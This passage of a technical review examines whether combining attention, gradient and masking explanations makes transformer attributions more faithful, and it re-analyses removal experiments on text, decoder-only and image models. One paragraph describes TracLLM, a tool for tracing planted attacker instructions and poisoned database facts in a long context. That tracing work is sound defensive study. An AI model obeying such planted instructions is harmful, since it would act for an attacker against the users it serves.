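$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\,W\big(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha_{h,t}\, v_{h,t}\big)$$

where $\alpha_{h,t}$ and $v_{h,t}$ are the attention weight and value vector that the placeholder would have in the same position. Suppose "dull" contributes $W\alpha_t v_t = -0.6$ and the placeholder would contribute $-0.1$. LIME's score is then $1.5 \times (-0.5) = -0.75$, and a different placeholder would give a different score.

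In these formulas, attention measures how much the classification token draws on a word, the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the word's vector, and LIME measures the effect of replacing the word. The three measures overlap because each contains $\alpha_t$, but attention is always positive and does not depend on the final layer.

The difference appears on real text. In a sentence calling attention-based explanations "popular but questionable", Lopardo and colleagues found that attention ranked "popular" highest and no other method did. Only LIME and input times gradient showed that "questionable" counted against a positive classification.

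Their model has only one layer and no residual connections or feed-forward blocks, so the exact formulas do not apply to a full transformer. But the extra layers are unlikely to make the three quantities more alike.

### Averaging answers to different questions

If the methods measure different quantities, they have no common true value $t$, and the argument that began with $s_j - t$ does not apply. Borisov and colleagues state the missing premise explicitly. They assume that a true attribution exists and that the available explanations can be combined to recover it.

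A model with one input shows what goes wrong without that premise. Let $f(x) = x^2$ and let the input be $x = 1$. The gradient is 2, and integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives a score of 1. Both are correct. The table uses each score as a forecast of how the output will change:

| Question | True answer | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the output rise if $x$ rises by 0.1? | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
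| How much does the output fall if $x$ becomes 0? | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

On both questions, the average is worse than the method that suits the question, so nobody who knew which question they were asking would choose it. Its squared error is still lower than the methods' average squared error, as the equation requires. Rescaling or ranking the scores removes the difference in scale that data scientists pointed out in the study by Krishna and colleagues, but not the difference in meaning.

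Averaging can sometimes answer a useful question about a training procedure rather than about one model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider two closely correlated features, such as a borrower's income and debt-to-income ratio. Models retrained on the same data with different random seeds can disagree about which feature matters more, and each ranking can be right for its own model. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (without ties). Averaging SHAP scores over 25 or more retrained models gives a stable result by treating the two features as tied. The tie correctly describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but it may be wrong about the one model a bank uses.

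If a user only needs a shortlist, one reply to the objection is to combine the top features of each method as sets, ignoring their order. Pratama and Tseng concluded that this was more defensible than averaging SHAP and LIME scores. However, LIME's highest-ranked feature was eleventh for SHAP, so keeping only the features in both top tens would discard it.

The best reply is to choose the question before combining the methods. When Decker and colleagues minimise infidelity, they use each method's scores to predict the measured drop in the output. The scores don't have to measure the same thing, just as a weather forecast can combine pressure and humidity. In the example with $x^2$, this procedure would give all the weight to integrated gradients for the removal question and all of it to the gradient for the small increase. The reply applies only to weights fitted to a stated target, which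 plain averages and rank voting don't have.

Fixing the question also makes direct fitting a strong competitor to combining methods. If the aim is to predict what happens when someone masks part of an input, software can mask many parts, run the model and fit the scores to the results, as KernelSHAP does. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this general approach of defining the task and then querying the model repeatedly. Given enough runs, a direct fit on the same measure must match or beat any mixture of existing explanations, because the mixture is one of the candidates it can choose from.

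The case for combining is strongest when the model can be run only a few times. An image with 196 patches has 196 scores to estimate, and 50 masked runs are far too few to determine them. Those 50 runs can reasonably determine the seven weights needed to combine seven explanations, provided that the explanations together already contain most of the answer. This advantage shrinks if the ensemble includes methods that need many runs of their own, such as occlusion or integrated gradients with hundreds of steps.

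## Removal experiments on text models

Combining attention, gradients and masking should help only if their errors differ enough, which has to be tested on real models. In the most informative text experiment, Eggen and colleagues compared 14 explanation methods on BERT classifiers. The classifiers judged the sentiment of single sentences (SST-2) or whole film reviews (IMDb), or sorted news articles by topic (AG News).

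The researchers replaced removed tokens with a mask token and computed three scores. For comprehensiveness, they removed the top 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and for sufficiency, they kept only those tokens. The third was an F1 score, for which they kept only the top 20%. It is high when the model still predicts the same class as for the full text.

### What the gradient adds

Four of the methods differ only in whether they multiply attention by its gradient and whether they use all the attention weights or only those from the classification token. The table gives their comprehensiveness (higher is better), with two masking methods for comparison. "SST-2 short" contains only sentences of at most 15 tokens.

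| Method | SST-2 short | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed attention | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.132 | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Grad-SAM (all weights times gradient) | 0.169 | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Classification token's weights times gradient | 0.209 | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.216 | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.156 |
| Exact Shapley values over the input | 0.301 | – | – | – |

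On SST-2, multiplying by the gradient raises comprehensiveness by 0.080 with all the weights and by 0.093 with only the classification token's. Switching from all the weights to the classification token's adds 0.062 without the gradient and 0.075 with it. On IMDb, switching weights adds more (0.087 without the gradient and 0.121 with it) than multiplying by the gradient (0.069 with all the weights and 0.103 with only the classification token's). On AG News, each change adds about 0.06. So roughly half of the improvement over summed attention comes from using only the weights of the token that the final classifier uses, not from combining two signals.

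The summed-attention baseline may also be weaker than it should be. Eggen and colleagues' printed formula sums the weights from each token to the others, and softmax makes that sum one for every token. If their code does the same, the baseline ranks tokens arbitrarily. This could be a notation error, but the gain from 0.134 to 0.227 is safer evidence for the gradient than the gain from 0.072 to 0.152.

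The best fused method does well against SHAP but does not clearly beat it. On SST-2, their comprehensiveness scores differ by less than the reported uncertainty of 0.013. On IMDb, the fused method is well ahead on comprehensiveness, but SHAP is ahead on sufficiency (0.179 against 0.208, where lower is better) and on F1 (0.859 against 0.812). Which method is better on long texts therefore depends on whether the test removes the important words or keeps them. On AG News, SHAP leads slightly on comprehensiveness, and the other two scores are practically equal.

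Exact Shapley values have the best results on all three scores for short sentences, partly because they are calculated by replacing words with the same mask token the test uses. But computing them takes 32,768 runs of the model for a sentence of 15 tokens, while the fused method takes one forward and one backward pass. Eggen and colleagues report no running times, but the fused method uses so few passes that it is attractive even when it only matches SHAP.

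### The missing gradient-only baseline

A method that multiplies attention by gradients should beat both attention alone and gradients alone. Eggen and colleagues tested attention alone, but not input times gradient, integrated gradients or any other method that uses gradients without attention. Their results therefore show that gradients improve attention, but do not show whether attention improves gradients.

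An older study gives a rough idea of what the missing baseline might have scored. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, tested several gradient methods on a BERT classifier for SST-2. The gradient methods scored between 0.199 and 0.223 on comprehensiveness, while attention rollout scored 0.074. Integrated gradients had the highest score, which is very close to the fused method's 0.227.

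The two sets of numbers are on different scales, however. Eggen and colleagues add up the drops in probability at three removal levels and divide by five, whereas Ferrando and colleagues add up four drops and divide by six. Dividing by the number of levels instead gives an average drop of 0.38 for the fused method and 0.33 for integrated gradients. But the second average includes a test that removes only 5% of the tokens, which usually lowers the probability less than removing 10% or more. If that test caused a drop of 0.20, the average over the other three would also be 0.38. The two groups also used different trained models, so the comparison is inconclusive, but it shows no sign of a large gain from adding attention.

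Ferrando and colleagues provide a clearer case of a combination that beats gradient methods. Their method, ALTI, combines attention weights with activations and uses no gradients. It splits the output of each attention block into one vector per input token, accounting for the value vectors, the residual connection and LayerNorm. A token scores highly if its vector lies close to the block's output. ALTI then multiplies the layers' scores together, as rollout does.

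ALTI had higher comprehensiveness than the best gradient method in all six main comparisons, which covered three models and four datasets. Its lead ranged from 0.04 to 0.14 and was largest on the long Yelp reviews. It did better on sufficiency in five comparisons and tied in one. Rollout multiplies the layers in the same way but did far worse, so the improvement must come from what ALTI uses in place of the raw attention weights. Ferrando and colleagues left out masking methods such as SHAP, so their results don't show whether ALTI is better than the best single method.

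### Choosing one explanation for each input

Another approach is to pick the best explanation for each input instead of averaging them. Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022) did this in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, with explanations made from attention alone. To turn a transformer's attention weights into one score per token, a user can average the heads, multiply them or select one, do the same with the layers, and then read the result in one of four ways, such as taking the classification token's row or column. For BERT, with 12 heads and 12 layers, this gives 14 × 14 × 4 = 784 candidate explanations.

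To choose between them, the researchers replace one token at a time with the token for unknown words and record the drop in the predicted probability, $\Delta_i$. A candidate's score on their measure, Ranked Faithful Truthfulness (RFT), is

$$\text{RFT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{v_i}{r_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $r_i$ is the rank of token $i$ by the size of its attribution. The value $v_i$ is $\Delta_i$ if the attribution is positive, $-\Delta_i$ if it is negative and $-|\Delta_i|$ if it is zero. Suppose the drops for three tokens are 0.30, 0.10 and −0.05. A candidate with positive scores in that order gets an RFT of 0.111, and one that swaps the first two tokens gets 0.078, so the procedure keeps the first.

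On BERT, the chosen explanations had a higher RFT than both LIME and integrated gradients in all ten tests, which covered seven datasets. The researchers also tried a version that needs less computation, which finds the best setup for a batch of inputs and then uses it for all later inputs. The table gives each method's mean rank among ten, where 1 is best. The last column is instead based on agreement with the words or sentences that human annotators marked as decisive, on the five datasets that have such annotations.

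| Explanation | Mean rank on RFT | Mean rank on human annotations |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| Average attention from the classification token | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| One setup for all inputs | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Best setup for each input | 2.4 | 3.6 |

Choosing a setup for each input gives the highest RFT, but this approach selects the setup by its RFT. Its lead over average attention and the fixed setup, which are both among the candidates, is therefore guaranteed and is not evidence of faithfulness. Its lead over LIME and integrated gradients is not guaranteed, but it takes the best of 784 explanations per input, while those methods produce only one.

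Choosing a setup separately for each input loses its advantage over a fixed setup on the human annotations, which played no part in the selection. Agreement with people measures plausibility, so this does not prove that the chosen explanations are less faithful, but it leaves no independent evidence for choosing per input. Even the fixed setup, despite having the best mean rank, did worse than either LIME or integrated gradients on three of the five annotated datasets.

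The study does not discuss another problem with the selection step. Measuring RFT requires the drop $\Delta_i$ for every token, and those drops are already an explanation: occlusion applied to single tokens. Using them as attributions gives the highest possible RFT, because every sign is right and the largest drops get the top ranks. In the example above, this raises RFT from 0.111 to 0.122. So anyone who trusts RFT as a selection criterion could skip the 784 attention explanations and use occlusion. Choosing among attention explanations makes sense only if they contain something that RFT does not measure, and in that case RFT is a poor way to choose.

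Mylonas and colleagues picked RFT partly because it correlated better with human annotations than a simpler removal score (0.73 against 0.66 on average for BERT). This reason holds only if plausible explanations are also faithful.

Selecting a setup for each input took 3 seconds per short social media post and 132 seconds per film review, compared with 0.4 and 3.5 seconds for integrated gradients. Once the fixed setup is known, using it takes less than 0.01 seconds.

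### Disagreement on a newer classifier

*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP, LIME, occlusion, input times gradient and attention times gradient on a version of DeBERTa-v3 with about 400 million parameters. DeBERTa-v3 is a more recent relative of BERT that handles a token's content and position separately. The model sorted medical abstracts into five categories without training on that task.

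The study measured only agreement between methods. For each pair, the researchers took the 20 highest-scoring tokens from each method and divided the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. The average was 0.27, so two methods typically shared eight or nine of their top 20 tokens. SHAP and attention times gradient agreed least, averaging 0.19, or about six shared tokens.

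Agreement was highest for abstracts on tumours (0.33) and lowest for the vague category of general pathological conditions (0.17), which the model recognised only 6% of the time. The paper concludes that agreement follows predictive performance and recommends using several methods together. However, each category's figure comes from a single abstract, so the differences between categories could just be differences between five texts. Fused and single methods still disagree on a newer model, which leaves room for a combination to help, but Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues did not merge the explanations or run a removal test. They list comprehensiveness and sufficiency as future work.

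### Decoder-only language models

Chatbots and other text generators use decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the tokens before it. These models have no classification token, so explanation methods use the last position instead, and each generated token needs its own explanation. Huang and Chan (2026) adapted the product of attention and gradients to these models in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. Their method, Grad-ELLM, replaces the softmax weights with a smoother measure of how well queries and keys match, so that more tokens receive some credit.

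Their removal test is gentler than masking a fixed share of the text. It keeps or blanks each token at random, with probabilities that depend on the token's attribution, and measures how much the model's next-token predictions change. Huang and Chan first adjust the scores so that every method keeps the same number of tokens on average. The table gives averages over five datasets, and higher is better on both tests.

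| Model | Test | Grad-ELLM | Best other method | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Remove important tokens | 0.919 | 0.887 (DeepLIFT) | 0.779 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Keep important tokens | 0.487 | 0.505 (DeepLIFT) | 0.427 |
| Mistral-7B | Remove important tokens | 0.520 | 0.517 (DeepLIFT) | 0.499 |
| Mistral-7B | Keep important tokens | 0.454 | 0.467 (input times gradient) | 0.365 |
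| Llama-3.1-70B | Remove important tokens | 0.420 | 0.416 (attention) | 0.377 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Keep important tokens | 0.593 | 0.619 (attention) | 0.510 |

Grad-ELLM has the best average on the removal test for all three models, but not on the keeping test for any of them. Its only sizeable lead, on Llama-3.1-8B, depends on one dataset, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Scores on BoolQ reach 2.4, while those on the other four datasets are below 1. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.550, behind attention (0.567) and value zeroing (0.568), which blanks one token's internal vector at a time.

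The leads on the other two models are only 0.003 and 0.004, and the choice of settings could easily account for them. Huang and Chan tried combining 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 layers and kept whichever number did best on the same two tests for each dataset and model. Most of the other methods ran with their default settings.

Grad-ELLM was also no better than the methods it combines when the researchers deleted tokens outright. On Mistral, deleting tokens by their last-layer attention scores changed the predicted answer more often than deleting them by their Grad-ELLM scores (0.302 against 0.271). Huang and Chan suggest that Grad-ELLM spreads its scores widely, which helps on random removal but makes the order of the top tokens unreliable.

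Another version of the test froze the attention weights at their original values, so that removing a token could not redirect attention. Methods that multiply attention by gradients also assume fixed attention weights, so this test should suit them. Yet Grad-ELLM came seventh of nine on Llama-3.1-8B for both removing and keeping tokens. On Mistral it came first for removing and seventh for keeping. Its clearest advantage is speed. It took 0.32 seconds per film review on Llama-3.1-8B, about half as long as input times gradient, while value zeroing took 45 seconds.

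*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) combines three signals instead of two. It adds a score based on second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient changes, to the effect of masking the token. It then multiplies the sum by the attention-weighted information that flows from the token to the prediction. The second derivatives are meant to help where the gradient is close to zero, but in the paper's example, $\log(1+e^z)$ for very negative $z$, the second derivative is just as close to zero as the first. The masking term is therefore more likely to find a decisive word in such cases.

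The researchers tested HETA on 2,000 texts, each made of an irrelevant story passage followed by a science passage that contains the answer to a question. A method scores well if it puts its attributions on the evidence for the answer and not on the story. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on four models, while the best competitor, ReAGent, scored between 3.35 and 3.78. These scores don't fit the paper's definition, because the difference between the two passages cannot exceed one if the attributions sum to one. The test also measures plausibility, since two other language models marked the evidence.

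Pramanik and colleagues also report that HETA scores highest on faithfulness, using the older versions of the random removal tests. Huang and Chan found that those versions reward methods for keeping more tokens. On film reviews, random scores beat every established method on the older keeping test, so leading on that test is weak evidence of faithfulness.

The strongest test on decoder-only models comes from *TracLLM* (2025), which presents a tool for finding the passages in a long context that led a model to its answer, such as false instructions planted by an attacker. The experimenters plant the text themselves, so they know which passages the tool should find. The tool can merge the scores of several methods by taking each passage's maximum. Unlike multiplying scores, this lets a single method give a passage a high score, whether that method is right or wrong.

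On Llama-3.1-8B, the full tool was barely more precise than the simplest method, which runs the model on each passage alone and checks how probable the answer becomes. With planted instructions, the tool's precision was the same on two datasets and 0.01 higher on the third (0.96 against 0.95). With false facts planted in a searchable database, its precision was 0.02 to 0.03 higher on all three datasets. The tool took roughly 50 to 120 times as long. It also changes how the search proceeds and how Shapley values are averaged, so these small gains may not come from merging.

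Each planted passage in these experiments can usually produce the answer on its own, which favours checking passages one at a time. That check can fail when two passages produce the answer only together, for example when one tells the model to output Bob's favourite phrase and the other gives the phrase. Combining methods can help more in such cases, but the main comparison in *TracLLM* contains few of them.

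## Removal experiments on image models

Most experiments on merging finished explanations use images. They work like the text experiments, except that researchers blur, blank or block parts of a picture instead of masking words.

### Optimised weights on two transformers

The most direct evidence comes from Decker and colleagues, who fitted a separate set of weights for each of 500 ImageNet photographs. Three of the five classifiers they explained were convolutional networks, an older design that scans a picture with small learned filters. The other two were the "tiny" versions of the transformers DeiT and Swin. DeiT follows the standard image transformer, while Swin restricts attention to small windows that shift from layer to layer.

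The ensemble combined seven explanation methods. Input times gradient, integrated gradients, Grad-SHAP and SmoothGrad all use gradients with respect to the pixels. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ use gradients to weight the activations near the end of the network, while EigenCAM extracts the dominant pattern in those activations without gradients. The researchers fitted the ensemble's weights separately for each image on 50 blurred maskings and tested them on 200 new ones.

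| Explanation | DeiT infidelity | DeiT faithfulness correlation | Swin infidelity | Swin faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.507 | 0.122 | 0.444 | 0.094 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.392 | 0.297 | 0.367 | 0.208 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.385 | 0.311 | 0.373 | 0.227 |
| EigenCAM | 0.568 | 0.058 | 0.439 | 0.107 |
| Plain average of all seven | 0.449 | 0.237 | 0.377 | 0.213 |
| Weights optimised for infidelity | 0.335 | 0.372 | 0.335 | 0.275 |

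Lower infidelity and higher correlation are better. On DeiT, the plain average had lower infidelity than the seven methods' mean of 0.48, but higher infidelity than Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. In all ten comparisons, covering every network and both measures, the plain average did better than the methods' mean score and worse than the best single method.

Compared with the best single method, the optimised weights lowered infidelity by 13% on DeiT, 9% on Swin, and 7% to 11% on the convolutional networks. Since the procedure minimises infidelity, this improvement was almost guaranteed, and it mainly shows that 50 maskings are enough to find good weights. The gain in faithfulness correlation is more informative. It was about 20% on both transformers and 2% to 5% on the convolutional networks. But this measure is only partly independent of infidelity, because it used the same kind of blurring and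 also compared the predicted and actual drops in the output.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from mixing. The table's best single method has the best average over all images, whereas the optimised weights can change from image to image, and they ranged from almost 0 to almost 1. If Grad-CAM had an infidelity of 0.3 on half the images and 0.5 on the other half, and SmoothGrad had the reverse, each would average 0.4, but choosing the better one for each image would give 0.3 without any mixing.

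A fair baseline would therefore measure all seven methods on the same 50 maskings and keep the best one for that image. This would need no extra runs of the model, but Decker and colleagues do not report it. Their examples suggest that choosing among methods matters, because on some DeiT images the procedure gave zero weight to heatmaps that had visibly failed. The procedure also weighted six versions of LIME, which differed in how they divided the image and how strongly they favoured short explanations. When the object was small, it gave more weight to the versions that highlighted only a few regions.

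Decker and colleagues tested the idea of complementary strengths more directly on ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, with 100 images. Three gradient methods together reached an infidelity of 2.82, and three masking methods (LIME, Shapley values and feature ablation) reached 2.92. Combining all six reached 2.76, only 2% better than the gradient methods alone. In another test, infidelity fell from 2.69 with two methods to 2.46 with three, but only to 2.43 with seven.

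None of the seven methods in the main experiment uses attention, so the results cannot show whether attention adds anything to gradients and activations. The comparison may also have favored the transformers, because a method that multiplies attention by gradients could have beaten Grad-CAM and left less room for improvement.

### Transfer to other removal tests

Weights fitted to one test are more useful if they also improve results on other tests. Decker and colleagues checked this only on ResNet-18, with a partly different set of methods. That set included guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, and VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies under random noise.

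Changing the fill for the masked regions made little difference. With zeros instead of blur, the weights fitted for infidelity scored 2.82, compared with 3.14 for the best single method. With the image's mean colour, the scores were 2.78 and 3.10.

The ROAD (Remove and Debias) test gave a different result. It removes the highest-scoring pixels, fills the gaps with noisy estimates from the neighbouring pixels, and measures the change in the model's confidence, where a larger drop is better.

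| Explanation | Top 10% removed | Average over 10% to 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| VarGrad | −2.37 | −9.84 |
| Guided backpropagation | −3.09 | −9.77 |
| Plain average | −2.21 | −9.57 |
| Weights fitted for infidelity | −2.66 | −9.50 |
| Weights fitted for infidelity and stability | −3.30 | −10.25 |
| Weights fitted for stability | −3.36 | −10.37 |

The weights fitted for infidelity did worse than the best single method in both columns, and slightly worse than the plain average over the full range. Weights fitted only to make the explanation more stable under small changes to the input gave the best results, although the fitting used no masked images.

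The likely reason is that guided backpropagation and VarGrad were the two most stable methods on this network and also the two best on ROAD over the full range, so fitting for stability would have favoured them. Fitting for stability may not favour the best methods on other networks. On a standard image transformer, it would probably favour attention rollout, which was very stable but poor at finding the object in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues. Nobody has run the ROAD comparison on the two transformers.

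### Averages and votes on convolutional networks

Two other studies merged more methods but used only convolutional networks. Nishankar and colleagues found that rankings of explanation methods on such networks do not reliably hold for transformers, so the two studies are better evidence about merging rules than about which methods to merge.

Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues merged twelve explanation methods on ResNet-18, using 500 images from 50 classes. They measured faithfulness mainly by pixel flipping, which, like the deletion curve, removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so a lower result is better. Averaging the methods' standardised scores gave a result of 0.023, compared with a mean of 0.051 for the twelve methods used individually.

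That comparison is with the average method. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues state that for every kind of quality they measured, some single method did better than the ensembles. They do not report the single methods' scores, so the size of the gap is unknown. The best method varied by measure, and they see the main benefit of an ensemble as satisfactory performance on all of them. This is a reasonable argument for users who cannot find the best method, but it is not evidence that ensembles are more faithful.

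The merging procedure strongly affected the scores. Standardising with the median and interquartile range instead of the mean and standard deviation gave the average a score of 0.061, worse than the typical single method. The merger trained on object outlines scored about 0.10, twice as bad as the typical method, which is consistent with its being trained to match outlines rather than the model's behaviour. Weighting the methods by measured quality gave 0.024, no better than the plain average, and took 49 seconds per image instead of about 0.1.

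Xu and colleagues applied the four voting rules to ten methods. In each image, they replaced the 20 highest-ranked of 256 patches with the dataset's mean colour and measured the classifier's accuracy, which should fall if those patches matter. They describe a second measure as the share of predictions that change, but they mark lower values as better, so it must actually be the share that stays the same. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion photographs.

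| Explanation | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet predictions unchanged | DermaMNIST accuracy | DermaMNIST predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Plain average | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Borda count, all ten methods | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Borda count, filtered | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, all ten | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
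| Reciprocal rank fusion, filtered | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Schulze, all ten | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Schulze, filtered | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Kemeny–Young, all ten | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Kemeny–Young, filtered | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

In these experiments, lower accuracy after removal is better. On ImageNet, the plain average and all four votes over the full set had higher accuracy than the best single method. After filtering, all four votes had lower accuracy (0.30 to 0.32) than the best single method (0.34). On DermaMNIST, filtered voting did best on both measures.

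On ImageNet, however, the best single method still had the lowest share of unchanged predictions, 0.34 against 0.37 or more for the other methods. The 0.34 may be a misprint. In the other ImageNet rows, accuracy is 74% to 84% of the share of unchanged predictions, because some of those predictions were wrong to begin with. A share of 0.34 should therefore give an accuracy of about 0.25 to 0.29, which would be the best in the table. If the 0.34 is a misprint, filtered voting could have done best on both measures here too.

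A more important doubt is about why the filter helps. It keeps the smallest number of top explanations whose rankings pass the noise model's test, and Xu and colleagues credit the gain to satisfying that model. But the filter also drops poor methods, which would improve almost any vote.

Two comparisons could separate these causes, one with the plain average of the same filtered set, which doesn't rely on a noise model, and one with a vote over an equally small set of good explanations that fails the test. Xu and colleagues report neither. The two causes also overlap, because a method that ranks patches almost at random will lie far from the consensus and worsen the fit to the noise model. The test may therefore work mainly by detecting outliers, even though an outlier could be the only correct method.

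The ensembles gained almost nothing when they were used to choose which patches to keep instead of which to remove. On ImageNet, accuracy was 0.62 for the best single method and for every vote, with or without filtering. Xu and colleagues call their results preliminary and say that the effects of patch size, the number of masked patches, the explanation methods' settings, and the number and type of datasets and models need further study.

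### Attention and gradients against Grad-CAM

Fused methods that multiply attention by gradients need to beat both attention alone and Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with activations. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* tested all of these on one transformer that classified breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The test set had 116 scans. The researchers removed a patch by blocking all attention to it, so it dropped out of the calculation.

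| Explanation | Signals | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | none | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Last-layer attention | attention | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Attention rollout | attention | 0.413 | 0.565 |
| Grad-SAM | attention and gradient | 0.412 | 0.525 |
| GMAR | attention and gradient | 0.445 | 0.531 |
| Gradient attention rollout | attention and gradient | 0.336 | 0.621 |
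| Grad-CAM | activation and gradient | 0.336 | 0.637 |

Gradient attention rollout, which works much like TransMM, clearly beat attention alone on both tests. Grad-SAM and GMAR use the same two signals but did no better than attention alone, so the formula mattered at least as much as the choice of signals. Grad-SAM probably fell short because it uses all tokens' attention, which also hurt it in the text experiments, and GMAR probably did because it ignores the sign of the gradient.

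To estimate what the gradient contributes, the study also averaged the other methods' maps over the three classes, so that they no longer depended on the class, just as attention alone does not. Gradient attention rollout then scored 0.409 on deletion, level with plain attention, and Grad-CAM did worse, at 0.475. Most of the advantage of both methods therefore seems to come from using information about the class being explained. However, the averaged versions also used absolute gradients instead of positive ones, so losing the sign could explain part of the drop.

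Gradient attention rollout, the attention-based combination, did no better than Grad-CAM. The two tied on deletion, and their small difference on insertion was well within the margin of error. The test was small and used one weak classifier, which was right on only 57% of the scans, so it cannot rule out a modest difference in either direction.

Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, compared the same two methods on four transformers, using 520 photographs of blood cells and 117 breast ultrasound images. They concluded that Grad-CAM consistently did better, but their numbers are more mixed. In the table below, ViT is the standard image transformer and DINO is a version whose initial training used no labels.

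| Network | Test | Blood cells: Grad-CAM | Blood cells: gradient rollout | Ultrasound: Grad-CAM | Ultrasound: gradient rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Deletion | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| ViT | Insertion | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| DeiT | Deletion | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| DeiT | Insertion | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| DINO | Deletion | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| DINO | Insertion | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
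| Swin | Deletion | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Swin | Insertion | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Grad-CAM won ten of the sixteen comparisons, tied one and lost five. It won every comparison on DeiT and DINO, but gradient rollout had the better deletion score on both datasets with ViT and Swin. Grad-CAM lost both tests on blood cells with Swin. A user would have to check which method suits their network, and the study offers no combination of the two that would avoid this. It also has no baseline that uses attention alone, so the gradient's contribution cannot be isolated.

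### Refinements of attention times gradients

FocusViT adds head weights and layer skipping to the product of attention and gradients. Ali and colleagues tested it on a standard image transformer that they fine-tuned on five sets of photographs. The table gives the faithfulness correlation, where higher is better and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Attention rollout | Grad-CAM | Relevance propagation | FocusViT |
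|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.0216 | 0.0293 | 0.0323 | 0.0350 |
| Dogs | 0 | 0 | 0.0233 | 0.0336 |
| Indoor scenes | 0.0463 | 0.0211 | 0.0186 | 0.0500 |
| Caltech-101 objects | 0.0152 | 0.0087 | 0.0122 | 0.1558 |
| Pets | 0.0239 | 0.0197 | 0.0063 | 0.0635 |

FocusViT came first on all five datasets, while LIME and SHAP scored below 0.004 on each. But nearly all the values are close to zero. A correlation of 0.035 means the scores account for about 0.1% of the variation in the model's output under masking. FocusViT's lead over relevance propagation on Flowers is less than 0.003, and Ali and colleagues give no margins of error, so this difference could be noise.

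The exception is Caltech-101, where FocusViT scored ten times as high as the next method. If the decimal point is misplaced, the correct score would be 0.0156, just ahead of attention rollout and consistent with the results on the other datasets, but this can't be checked from the paper. The zeros for rollout and Grad-CAM on Dogs also look more like a failed calculation than a real result.

The low values probably reflect how the test masks the images as well as the quality of the explanations. Nishankar and colleagues used the same software library and also got values near zero for every method. Decker and colleagues, whose test blurred a fifth of the image at a time, got 0.31 for DeiT with Grad-CAM. If a test changes only a few scattered pixels, the model's output barely changes, leaving little change for the scores to predict.

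Ali and colleagues also combine four measures into one overall score, on which FocusViT leads by a wide margin. One of the four is sparseness, and they count lower values as better. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues count higher values as better, which fits the usual meaning of a sparse map as one concentrated on a few parts. FocusViT's lead therefore depends partly on treating more spread-out scores as better, although Ali and colleagues describe its maps as sparser than those of other methods.

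The comparison omits Grad-SAM and TransMM, the methods most similar to FocusViT. It does include an earlier combined method, since its relevance propagation method, Transformer Attribution, also uses gradients. But without TransMM or a version of FocusViT that lacks head weights and layer skipping, the results cannot show whether these additions improve on multiplying attention by gradients.

FocusViT chooses its starting layer by an insertion or deletion score. *Learn to Rank* (2026) goes further and trains a separate network to produce heatmaps that do well on both tests. The network learns from the model's outputs on images altered according to the network's own scores, and the paper presents this as combining the strengths of perturbation methods with those of methods that use gradients, activations or attention. Because training optimises smooth approximations of the insertion and deletion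 scores, good results on those two tests are expected. Evidence that the heatmaps are more faithful would have to come from a test not used in training.

Šula used separate test images and three measures to check whether sparse autoencoder features improve TransMM. Faithfulness correlation and pixel flipping work as before, but on whole patches. The third measure, SaCo, splits the patches into equal groups by score and masks one group at a time. Let $s_i$ be the score of group $i$ and $\Delta_i$ the drop in the output when that group is masked. Then

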